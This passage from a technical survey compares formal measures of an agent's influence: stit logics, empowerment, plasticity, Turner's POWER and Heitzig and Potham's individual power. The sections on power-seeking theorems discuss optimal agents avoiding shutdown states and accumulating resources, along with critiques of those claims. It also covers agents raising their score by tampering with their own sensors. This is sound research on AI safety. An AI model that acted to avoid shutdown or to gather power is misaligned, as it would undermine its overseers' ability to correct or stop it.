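"Seeing to it that" logics, or stit logics, can separate these cases. They treat time as a branching tree of possible histories, and each choice rules out some of the branches. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) compares several versions. In the Chellas version, an agent sees to everything that its current choice guarantees, including whatever was going to happen anyway, so the watcher counts as seeing to it that the hand reaches three. The deliberative version also requires that the outcome could have been false. This excludes the watcher but includes a monitor who triggers a shutdown that might otherwise not have happened.

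The deliberative condition is weaker than prevention because it requires only that the outcome be absent from some possible history, even if the agent couldn't have guaranteed its absence. In the driver's original table, she sees to a 5 by taking the highway, since the seaside road in the rain would have given 1. This seems to describe her situation better than saying she controls nothing. Requiring prevention excludes the clock, but also the monitor and the driver, even though both make a difference. Listing the ensurable and preventable sets separately, and removing whatever is inevitable or impossible, would keep those two cases.

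Influence over other people is harder to describe in either framework. Stit logics assume that agents choose independently, so, as Herzig and colleagues point out, one agent can make another see to something only if it was going to happen anyway. Sartor and Lorini (2021), in *The ethics of controllability as influenceability*, extend the approach to influence over autonomous agents and ask when such influence amounts to control. In a Cartesian frame, the other person's response is part of the column, so an adviser whose client follows nine recommendations in ten can't ensure that the client does anything.

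### Noise and the three panels

The same strictness applies to the button panels if the worlds are the four outcomes. Panel A's table has two rows and one column, with outcome 1 in the first row and outcome 2 in the second. Of the sixteen possible sets, the controllable ones are the eight that contain exactly one of outcomes 1 and 2.

On Panels B and C, any button can give any outcome. A column specifies what each of the four buttons would do, so there are 4⁴ = 256 columns, and all four outcomes appear in every row. The agent can ensure only the set of all four outcomes, which it can't prevent, so neither panel has any controllable sets. The two panels have the same table because a Cartesian frame doesn't record that button 1 on Panel B gives outcome 1 half the time.

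This is a serious defect, because if Panel B's buttons worked 99.9% of the time, there would still be no controllable sets, while at 100% there would be fourteen. Herzig and colleagues mention a similar problem in the logic of ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny held that people are able to do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions. An expert dart player is able to hit the bullseye in this sense, but a beginner who hits it by luck is not. Herzig and colleagues think no logic has satisfactorily captured this sense of ability.

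A probability threshold is the obvious fix. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, calls a set manageable if some choice brings it about with probability at least θ, given how other agents behave. But Marks sets no matching threshold for prevention, so a set can count as manageable even if the agent can't prevent it, as with the clock. On Panel C, the set {1, 2, 3} is manageable at θ = 0.75 because every button brings it about with at least that probability.

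A two-sided definition of control would require the agent to have one choice that makes the probability of S at least θ and another that makes it at most 1 − θ. The table shows how many sets are controllable under this definition.

| Threshold θ | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold has to be above 1/2, because otherwise a set that always has probability 1/2 passes both tests. With a threshold between 1/2 and 2/3, the two-sided version separates Panel B from Panel C, which the original definition could not do. The six sets that pass on Panel B are the pairs of outcomes. For instance, button 1 gives {1, 2} a probability of 2/3, and button 3 gives it 1/3.

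The incompatibility theorem still holds after this change if the probabilities of the columns don't depend on the agent's choice. By the reasoning in its proof, an observable set contains either all of a column or none of it. Every row therefore gives the set the same probability, which can't be both at least θ and at most 1 − θ when θ is above 1/2. The monotonicity result still holds only if the morphism also preserves the probabilities of the columns.

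Using a probability threshold also loses other useful properties. In all the stit logics that Herzig and colleagues survey, a single choice that ensures S and also ensures T ensures that both hold. This principle fails when θ is 0.6, because button 1 on Panel B meets the threshold for {1, 2} and for {1, 3} but not for their overlap, outcome 1, which has a probability of only 1/2.

A threshold also requires probabilities for what other agents will do. A player in Matching Pennies whose opponent shows heads 90% of the time controls whether the coins match at θ = 0.9, but loses that control if the opponent notices and starts choosing at random. Under the original definition, the player has no control in either case. This is too pessimistic when the opponent is careless, but it is safer when the opponent is likely to notice and adapt.

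Finally, the count still jumps, as it did for L-controllable states. In Panel B, it drops from six sets to none as θ passes 2/3. A graded measure would avoid this, and *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) uses a many-valued logic to generalise effectivity functions in that direction.

A simpler option is to record, for each set, the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities the agent can give it. On Panel A the difference is 1 for eight sets and 0 for the rest. On Panel B it is 1/3 for fourteen sets, and on Panel C it is 0 for all of them. Panel C now comes last, but comparing the other two means weighing complete control over eight sets against slight control over fourteen.

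## Influence as information: empowerment

A panel with four outcomes has sixteen sets of outcomes, so listing how far an agent can shift the probability of each set gives sixteen numbers, with no rule for combining them. Information theory provides a single number. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed treating an agent as the sender of a message and its own later sensors as the receiver. The agent's influence is then the number of bits it could send to itself through the world, a quantity the paper calls empowerment.

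Empowerment is meant to be a utility function that suits any agent without redesign for each new task. Chimpanzees compete for status, people save money, and players of board games such as Othello try to keep many legal moves open. Even someone with no plan gains from being able to do many different things later. On this view, an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control, while one that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has a choice between two futures.

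### A message to one's later self

Suppose an agent takes n actions, starting at time t, and then reads its sensor. If $A_t^n$ is the sequence of actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the reading, n-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}).$$

The world fixes the probability of each reading given each sequence, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the sequences. The agent need not choose them in the way that gives the maximum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal for a penalty, because she can quickly reach either side from there. Her empowerment is the same whether or not she dives. Effective empowerment, the information that her actual behaviour carries, would be zero if she always stood still.

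Mutual information is the same in both directions, but capacity isn't. Someone who can set the lever from the earlier example can send 0.53 bits to the lamp. Someone who controls the lamp, perhaps by lighting the bulb from a battery, can't move the lever by doing so, and the capacity from lamp to lever is therefore zero. Klyubin and colleagues call capacity causal because it requires complete control over the input. Capacity is causal only if the modeller builds the channel from interventions, as Salge and colleagues do, and not from observed frequencies.

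Capacity also depends on what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the two buttons on Panel A keep their usual effects or swap them. An agent that can see the wiring still has 1 bit of empowerment, but one that can't see it gets each outcome half the time whichever button it presses, so it has 0 bits. More generally, Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the current situation never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

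### Computing the bits

With one press, the agent at Panel A can produce two outcomes without error, which is worth 1 bit. Panel B treats all four buttons alike, so the best input is to press each a quarter of the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, with an entropy of 2 bits. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed is still uncertain by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 3\times\tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6 = 1.79 \text{ bits},$$

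so the empowerment is 2 − 1.79 = 0.21 bits. At Panel C, knowing the button doesn't help at all, and the empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. Panel A then has 2 effective outcomes, Panel B about 1.15 and Panel C 1. Without noise, the effective number is the number of final states the agent can reach and tell apart.

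Empowerment also changes smoothly with the noise. If the buttons on Panel B produce their outcomes 49% of the time instead of 50%, empowerment falls from 0.21 to 0.19 bits, whereas the number of L-controllable outcomes at L = 2 drops from four to zero.

Most channels are less symmetrical than Panel B, and the best input isn't obvious. The standard method for finding it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which begins with any distribution that gives every action some chance. It scores each action by how much its results differ from the average mix of results:

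$$d_a = \sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}.$$

It then multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d_a}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is one round for Panel B, starting from an agent that presses button 1 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

1. The average mix gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and each other outcome 2/9.
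2. Button 1 scores 0.085, because its usual result is already common. The other buttons score 0.280 each.
3. Multiplying by $2^{d_a}$ gives 0.530 for button 1 and 0.202 for each of the others.
4. These add up to 1.137, so the new probabilities are 0.466 and 0.178.

The round raises the information from 0.182 to 0.189 bits. Further rounds bring all four probabilities towards 1/4 and all four scores towards the capacity, 0.2075 bits. At every stage the capacity lies between the average and highest scores, so the user knows how far off the current estimate could be. Salge and colleagues warn that an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, even if it belongs in the best mix.

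The number of action sequences is a bigger difficulty. An agent with five actions has almost ten million possible ten-step sequences, and the basic method scores every one.

In a continuous world without noise, every slightly different push would leave a robot in a distinct position, so empowerment would always be at its maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise, which can represent the limited precision of the robot's motors or sensors. Empowerment, in bits, then depends partly on how much noise the modeller adds.

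### Reacting along the way

The definition of Klyubin and colleagues is open-loop, because the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. To see how much this can matter, suppose an agent can press a panel's buttons between one and ten times and can stop after any press. Each new outcome replaces the last, and only the final outcome counts.

At Panel C, the last press leaves each outcome with probability 1/4, whichever buttons the agent presses and however many times. Fixed sequences of presses therefore carry 0 bits.

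An agent that watches the panel can pick an outcome and press the button until it appears. The outcome appears within ten presses with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%; otherwise, the panel ends on one of the other three. When the agent picks each of the four outcomes equally often, the final outcome carries 2 − 0.40 = 1.60 bits about its choice. The input to this channel is a whole policy, such as "stop at outcome 3", instead of a list of button presses. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, notes that replacing action sequences with policies turns an open-loop capacity into a closed-loop one.

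The same strategy gives the values in the last column for the other panels, in bits.

| | One press | Up to ten presses, planned in advance | Up to ten presses, stopping on sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel B | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.99 |
| Panel C | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

Panel A goes from first place to last. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to matter little in most scenarios, but here it accounts for nearly all the empowerment at Panel B and all of it at Panel C. The buttons on Panel C still make no difference, so the agent's influence there comes entirely from being able to leave. If it had to press all ten times, it would have 0 bits of empowerment however closely it watched.

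### Directed information

Influence is harder to measure from a record of actions and observations when the agent reacts to what it observes. Suppose an agent at Panel C presses twice and chooses its second button to match the first outcome. The agent has influenced nothing, but its actions and observations share 2 bits of mutual information because information flowed from the panel to the agent.

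Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. For actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$, each followed by an observation, it is

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations reveal. For the agent that copies the panel, both terms are zero, and the 2 bits belong to the directed information from observations to actions. The two directed informations always add up to the mutual information, a rule that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) describe as a conservation law in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*.

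Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information that any reacting agent could produce. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) likewise maximises the directed information from actions to the states that follow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which the receiver sees the whole trajectory, and the value can reach the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions.

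Including the whole trajectory can greatly change the measured empowerment. If the record at Panel C included the number of presses, even fixed plans would carry at least log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, because the agent could choose any number from one to ten. The agent still could not influence the final outcome without watching.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the focus on the final state but let the agent react on the way. Their process empowerment is

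$$\mathfrak{E}^{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, I(S_{T+1};\, S_1^T, A_0^T \mid s_0),$$

where $S_1^T$ contains the states the agent observes before the final one, and the maximum is over policies that can respond to them.

They tested it on a grid where a narrow bridge, three steps long, crosses deadly water to a large open area. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a neighbouring square. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value therefore stays on the near side. Process empowerment accounts for the agent's ability to correct its course, so it rises steadily across the bridge, and an agent that follows it crosses.

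In a second test, a simple controller always steered to the right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. Tiomkin and colleagues mixed in moves towards higher empowerment, calculated three steps ahead. Both kinds of empowerment got the agent round the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did when one move in five was random.

These tests show that process empowerment can be a useful guide to behaviour, but it doesn't measure only influence. The formula counts anything the agent observes along the way that helps to predict the final state, including noise. Suppose the agent at Panel C presses once and walks away whatever happens. The final outcome is luck, but the agent saw it after the press, so its observation and the final state share all 2 bits. This makes process empowerment 2 bits, more than the 1.60 bits the agent achieves by deliberately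 waiting for an outcome.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes this noise. The difference between the two curves on the windy bridge may therefore overstate how much influence feedback gives the agent. They suggest a version without it, which leaves the intermediate observations out of the logarithm but still lets the agent react to them, but they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

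### How far ahead to look

Empowerment is defined for a chosen number of steps n, and changing n can change which states score well. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. Depending on where it started, the agent could reach between 2 and 5 cells in one step, between 11 and 46 in five steps, and roughly 23 to 85 in ten steps. The ten-step empowerment map was similar to a map of each cell's average distance to the others, a pattern the one-step map could hardly show.

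Looking further ahead doesn't always make empowerment more useful. Given enough steps, an agent that can stand still can reach any of the 100 cells from anywhere in the maze. Every cell then has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a central junction.

Noise can also gradually erase the effect of an early action. Suppose an agent sets the lever once, the first lamp in a row copies that setting with 90% reliability, and each later lamp copies the one before it with the same reliability. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits at the first lamp, 0.32 at the second, and 0.08 at the fifth.

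Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling an agent's death as a state in which all its actions have the same effect, so that its empowerment there is zero. If a predator is four steps away, one-step empowerment may not reflect the danger at all, which is a reason to calculate empowerment over more than one step.

### What the sensors record

Empowerment leaves out anything the agent changes without perceiving it, because the message ends at the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an open grid with a box it could push. When the agent sensed the box's position as well as its own, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. When the agent sensed only its own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box.

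The opposite error is more worrying. An agent that maximises sensor-based empowerment can raise its score by writing to its own sensors. Csaky gives the example of a camera that classifies its own display instead of the intended object. Suppose an agent at Panel C points its camera at a row of eight lamps that it can switch on and off. It can now send itself 8 bits, but it has no more influence over the panel than before.

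One reply is to measure capacity at the state of the world instead of at the sensor. Tiomkin and colleagues mention this option, and point out that the two coincide when the sensor gives full access to the relevant state. Csaky's work on "bridge interfaces", meaning the sensors, tools and permissions between an agent and its environment, bounds the difference when they don't. Let V be the part of the world that matters and $\tilde V$ the part that the sensor reports. Their capacities satisfy

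$$-\max_p H_p(\tilde V\mid V)\;\le\; C_V - C_{\tilde V}\;\le\;\max_p H_p(V\mid \tilde V),$$

where the maxima are over ways of choosing the actions. The sensor can understate influence only by as much as the world remains uncertain to someone who sees the reading. It can overstate influence only by as much as the reading remains uncertain to someone who knows the relevant part of the world. At Panel C, the outcome says nothing about the eight lamps, so the overstatement can be the full 8 bits.

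This reply works only if someone decides what belongs in V. The lamps are part of the world, so measuring capacity on the full world state would count all 8 bits again. The same problem arose with Cartesian frames, where adding detail to the possible worlds could add trivial control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the state count.

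Csaky tested what happens when nobody makes this choice. The agent had to find out four hidden bits, but could also control eight bits irrelevant to the task. An agent that maximised plain empowerment took control of the eight irrelevant bits and learned nothing about the hidden four. It succeeded 6.2% of the time, about the one-in-sixteen rate expected from guessing. An algorithm that ignored irrelevant controls succeeded every time, but someone had to specify what was relevant, which Csaky calls a normative decision.

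An agent can estimate sensor-based empowerment from its own experience alone, which is part of the measure's appeal. Measuring capacity on world states gives up this advantage because it requires a model of what the agent's sensors miss. This is less of a drawback for an engineer who built the environment, or for an outside observer with better instruments than the agent.

### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues use the term "plasticity" for the flow of bits from observations to actions. It measures how much an agent's observations shape its later actions. An agent that follows a fixed script has zero plasticity. The agent that copied the first outcome at Panel C had 2 bits of plasticity.

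Abel and colleagues prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and vice versa. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Hadi's report on a talk by Abel, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, describes the same relation among musicians. A violinist's empowerment is how much her playing affects the pianist and guitarist, and her plasticity is how much she responds to them.

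The two quantities trade off against each other over any given stretch of time. By the conservation law, they add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, and this total can't exceed what either stream could carry alone. Csaky derives a similar limit for an agent whose interface carries at most b bits, where any bit the agent uses for influence can't also be used for evidence.

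Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse keeps getting new information that it can respond to but can't affect. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light. From left to right, the mouse gradually gains control over the light and gets less new information from it.

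*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding policies with high plasticity. In a test environment with two states and two actions, the method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger environment, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to a room where every action sent it to a random square. It chose the random room, where it had no influence over where it went.

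In these results, "empowerment" means effective empowerment, the information that one agent's actual policy produces, whereas Klyubin and colleagues use the maximum over policies. For example, if a thermostat always switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off above, its past readings completely determine its actions. The actions then add nothing to the information already in those readings, so the directed information from actions to observations is zero, even though the thermostat keeps the room warm. The policy that Lucas and Precup found also picks one fixed action in each state, so it scores zero for the same reason.

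The trade-off therefore limits how unpredictable and how responsive an agent's behaviour can be at the same time, but not what the agent could do if it chose its actions differently. It is therefore weaker than the theorem that no outcome in a Cartesian frame is both controllable and observable, which holds for everything the agent could choose.

Even for effective empowerment, the limit constrains only agents close to it. Hadi reports Abel's point that an agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can increase either without giving up any of the other. The limit also applies only when both quantities cover the same period. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who took part in the discussion of Abel's talk, observed that many animals have high plasticity and low empowerment when young, and the reverse as adults.

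## Influence as the ability to attain goals

Empowerment counts every difference an agent can make, including switching eight lamps that nobody cares about. On a rival view, influence matters only for what it lets an agent achieve. Money gives a person power and chains take it away because both affect their ability to carry out almost any project. Turner and colleagues take this view and define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their definition helps explain why anyone would mind losing influence, which can't be explained by measuring influence in bits.

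The two approaches can disagree even in a world without noise. Suppose a traveller picks one of two cafés for lunch and one of two hotels for the night. On the coastal route, the left café leads only to the left hotel, and the right café only to the right hotel. On the inland route, each café leads to both hotels. On both routes, the traveller can choose between two cafés one step ahead and two hotels two steps ahead, so empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But a traveller who wants the left café and the right hotel can have both only on the inland route. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure, though they accept that computing empowerment over whole trajectories might fix the problem.

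### POWER

For a given reward function R, the best an agent can do from state s is its optimal value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. This is the largest discounted total reward that any policy can expect. POWER averages the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions, with two adjustments:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

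The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, it always gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, and its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the neighbour but must come straight back, it can collect a better neighbour's reward only every other step, and its POWER is 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

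If the agent remains in whatever outcome its press produces, POWER on the button panels is the expected reward from the best button. On Panel A, this is the average value of the better of two draws, 0.667. On Panel B, the best of the four outcomes is worth 0.8 on average and the other three 0.4, so a button that produces the best outcome half the time yields 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Every button on Panel C yields 0.5.

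POWER therefore ranks Panel A first and Panel C last. However, the 0.5 on Panel C doesn't represent any influence, since an agent with no buttons would also score 0.5. POWER fails Oberman's test because it counts luck as well as steering.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The ranking also depends on the distribution of rewards. If outcome 3 always had a reward of 1 and the others 0, POWER would be 0.5 on Panel B, 0.25 on Panel C and 0 on Panel A. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what holds for "most" distributions. They define "most" by comparing all the versions of a distribution D that reassign the same rewards to different states. A state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions if, for every D, at least as many versions give s more POWER than s′ as give it less.

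Their theorem applies if the futures available from s contain a copy of those available from s′. A future is useful if it is the single best one for some reward function, and the copy exists if swapping some pairs of states turns every useful future from s′ into a future from s. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount factor γ. If s also offers useful futures beyond the copy, the reverse claim, that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions, is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

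A comparison between Panel A and a panel whose only button gives outcome 3 shows how the proof works. Suppose outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The one-button panel is better, by 0.9 to 0.5. Swapping the rewards of outcomes 1 and 3 makes Panel A better, by 0.9 to 0.2. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the one-button panel into one that favours Panel A, and no two reward functions turn into the same one. Reward functions that favour the one-button panel can therefore never be a majority.

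A companion result compares two actions. Suppose the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after the other, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking those actions. Then, for most distributions, the action with more options is optimal at least as often as the other.

Turner and colleagues' argument requires less symmetry for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If there are at least two states where such an agent could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that are very different from the game's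 score.

An action that leads to more POWER is not by definition more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is usually a detour and is optimal with probability only 1/3.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and irregular noise can break the symmetry they require. The theorems don't cover the comparison between Panel B and Panel C, because no single button on Panel B makes all four outcomes equally likely. B's best button is still at least as good as C's for every reward function. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Their claim that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

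### Does the prior over rewards do the work?

Oberman calls the prior over reward functions the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems, citing Thorstad and Tarsney. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes the prior because it assumes almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The theorems describe what would happen if designers chose rewards without judgement, whereas people worried about AI want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make.

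*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that permuted goals reveal little about an agent's behaviour. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that the person is a criminal.

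Thorstad also describes replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland", a large network of states, all connected to each other, that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, so adding one would be an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up the method of counting permutations, which was also the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

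Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that designers may still find it hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument. That seems right, because the number of bad reward functions doesn't show how hard it is to find a good one.

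Oberman's summary doesn't quite fit Tarsney's objection. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the theorems assume a discounted sum of rewards and particular kinds of environment. Tarsney's results drop those assumptions but keep a prior that treats all outcomes alike. They concern an agent that has a randomly drawn utility function and must choose between two situations.

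- If one situation offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it offers more in every direction, so that the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger, the agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If the smaller set fits inside the larger only after a relabelling of outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely.

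Tarsney also proves that no such ranking covers every pair of options unless one knows something about the agent's goals.

The prior has very little effect on the comparison in the first two cases, where one set of futures contains the other, as with Panels B and C. Tarsney argues that survival is close to this case, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. His argument is weaker if the agent cares intrinsically about being switched off. The prior matters most when the comparison needs relabelling, as it does for Panel A and the one-button panel, and Thorstad's criticism is strongest there.

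Thorstad uses Dreamland to criticise predictions about behaviour, but it is also a problem for POWER as a measure of influence. With independent uniform rewards, an agent in a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99, compared with 0.5 in a single shutdown state. Giving the sheep-counting states nearly identical rewards would lower the figure to about 0.5, but someone would first have to decide that those states are nearly identical.

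### From goals to individual power

POWER also assumes that an agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that people have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues point out this problem and sketch a version of POWER that uses the best policies an agent knows. Their example has five possible final states, two of which require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 if the agent can find the three easy states, and to 0.83 if it can find all five.

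Heitzig and Potham build the agent's limitations into their measure from the start. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* aims to give AI systems an objective based on how much power people have. The system doesn't need to know what anyone wants. It considers many goals a person might have, where a goal g is a set of states in which the person would count as having succeeded. The person's goal-attainment capability in state s is

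$$C^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and the process ends there},\\[2pt] \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma_h$ is between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the final states gives the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. At $\gamma_h$ = 0.9, a goal that is certain in three steps scores 0.9³ = 0.73. A goal with an 80% chance of success on the next step and none afterwards scores about the same, 0.72.

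Heitzig and Potham derive part of this recursion from axioms, which require the capability to depend on an average of some function of its possible next values. The axioms don't determine that function, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power, so individual power, like empowerment, is the logarithm of an effective number of options. If ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational agent makes a single choice and its goals are the individual outcomes. Heitzig and Potham prove that the formula follows from seven axioms, up to the choice of unit and the value of ζ.

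| Axiom | Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | Only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal each belongs to | All goals count equally |
| I2, monotonicity | Power changes continuously and rises with every capability | Small changes cause no jumps |
| I3, independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect their ranking | Together with I1 and I2, makes power depend on a sum of f(C) over goals |
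| I4, unreachable goals | Adding a goal with a capability of zero changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and f is the same for any number of goals |
| I5, reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f is strictly convex |
| I6, delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor preserves rankings | f is a power of C, with an exponent ζ above 1 |
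| I7, composition additivity | Power in two separate environments adds up when goals combine one from each | The logarithm |

An agent with two copies of Panel A illustrates I7. It can guarantee any of four combined results, such as outcome 1 on one panel and outcome 2 on the other. That makes 2 bits, the sum of 1 bit for each panel. Without the logarithm, the numbers of options would multiply rather than add.

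I5 is the most contentious axiom. It implies that someone who can attain one goal with certainty but cannot attain another has more power than someone with a 50% chance of attaining each. How much more depends on ζ, which Heitzig and Potham recommend setting to 2.

Counting all goals equally brings back the problem of the prior in another form, because splitting one broad goal into twenty narrow ones gives that part of life more weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to list. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, which is the same weakness that Dreamland exposes in POWER.

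### What the person would do under each goal

The recursion averages over next states, whose probabilities depend on what the person does, so it needs a policy for how the person would behave under each goal. POWER assumes the best possible behaviour. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of human behaviour, so two people in identical surroundings can have different amounts of power. Someone who presses the wrong button on Panel A one time in ten has a capability of 0.9 for each of two goals, which gives them 0.70 bits of power at ζ = 2 instead of 1 bit.

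The Boltzmann policy is a common model of bounded rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to $e^{\beta q}$, where q is the option's value for the person's goal and β measures how rational the person is. If a menu has k items, each satisfying a different goal, and the right item has a value of 1 and the others 0, the person picks correctly with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$.

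With β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power is 1.80 bits for a menu of 5 items, 2.40 bits for 19 and 1.51 bits for 100. Power is highest at a length of $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or about 19 items. Beyond that length, the person's mistakes reduce power by more than the extra choice increases it. Empowerment would keep rising with the length of the menu, because it does not account for these mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant that carries out one of two orders from a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the person fails to confirm an order, the process starts again. At $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, an assistant that obeys immediately gives the person a capability of 0.891 for either goal. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay. If the person never made mistakes, asking for confirmation would only waste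 time.

Heitzig and Potham's fuller model mixes Boltzmann choices with habits and includes people's beliefs about what others will do. This makes the measure more realistic but easier to get wrong. If the model gives a person no chance of leaving a job, even if they wanted to, their capability for leaving is zero, although nothing prevents them from resigning. Assuming optimal behaviour has the opposite fault of overstating capability, as the lottery shows. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

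### How the panels compare

Suppose a fully rational agent has one of the four outcomes as its goal. If we ignore the discount for the single step, its capabilities for the four goals are 1, 1, 0 and 0 on Panel A, 1/2 each on Panel B, and 1/4 each on Panel C. The table combines these capabilities in several ways and includes POWER for comparison.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
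| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of attaining a goal drawn at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
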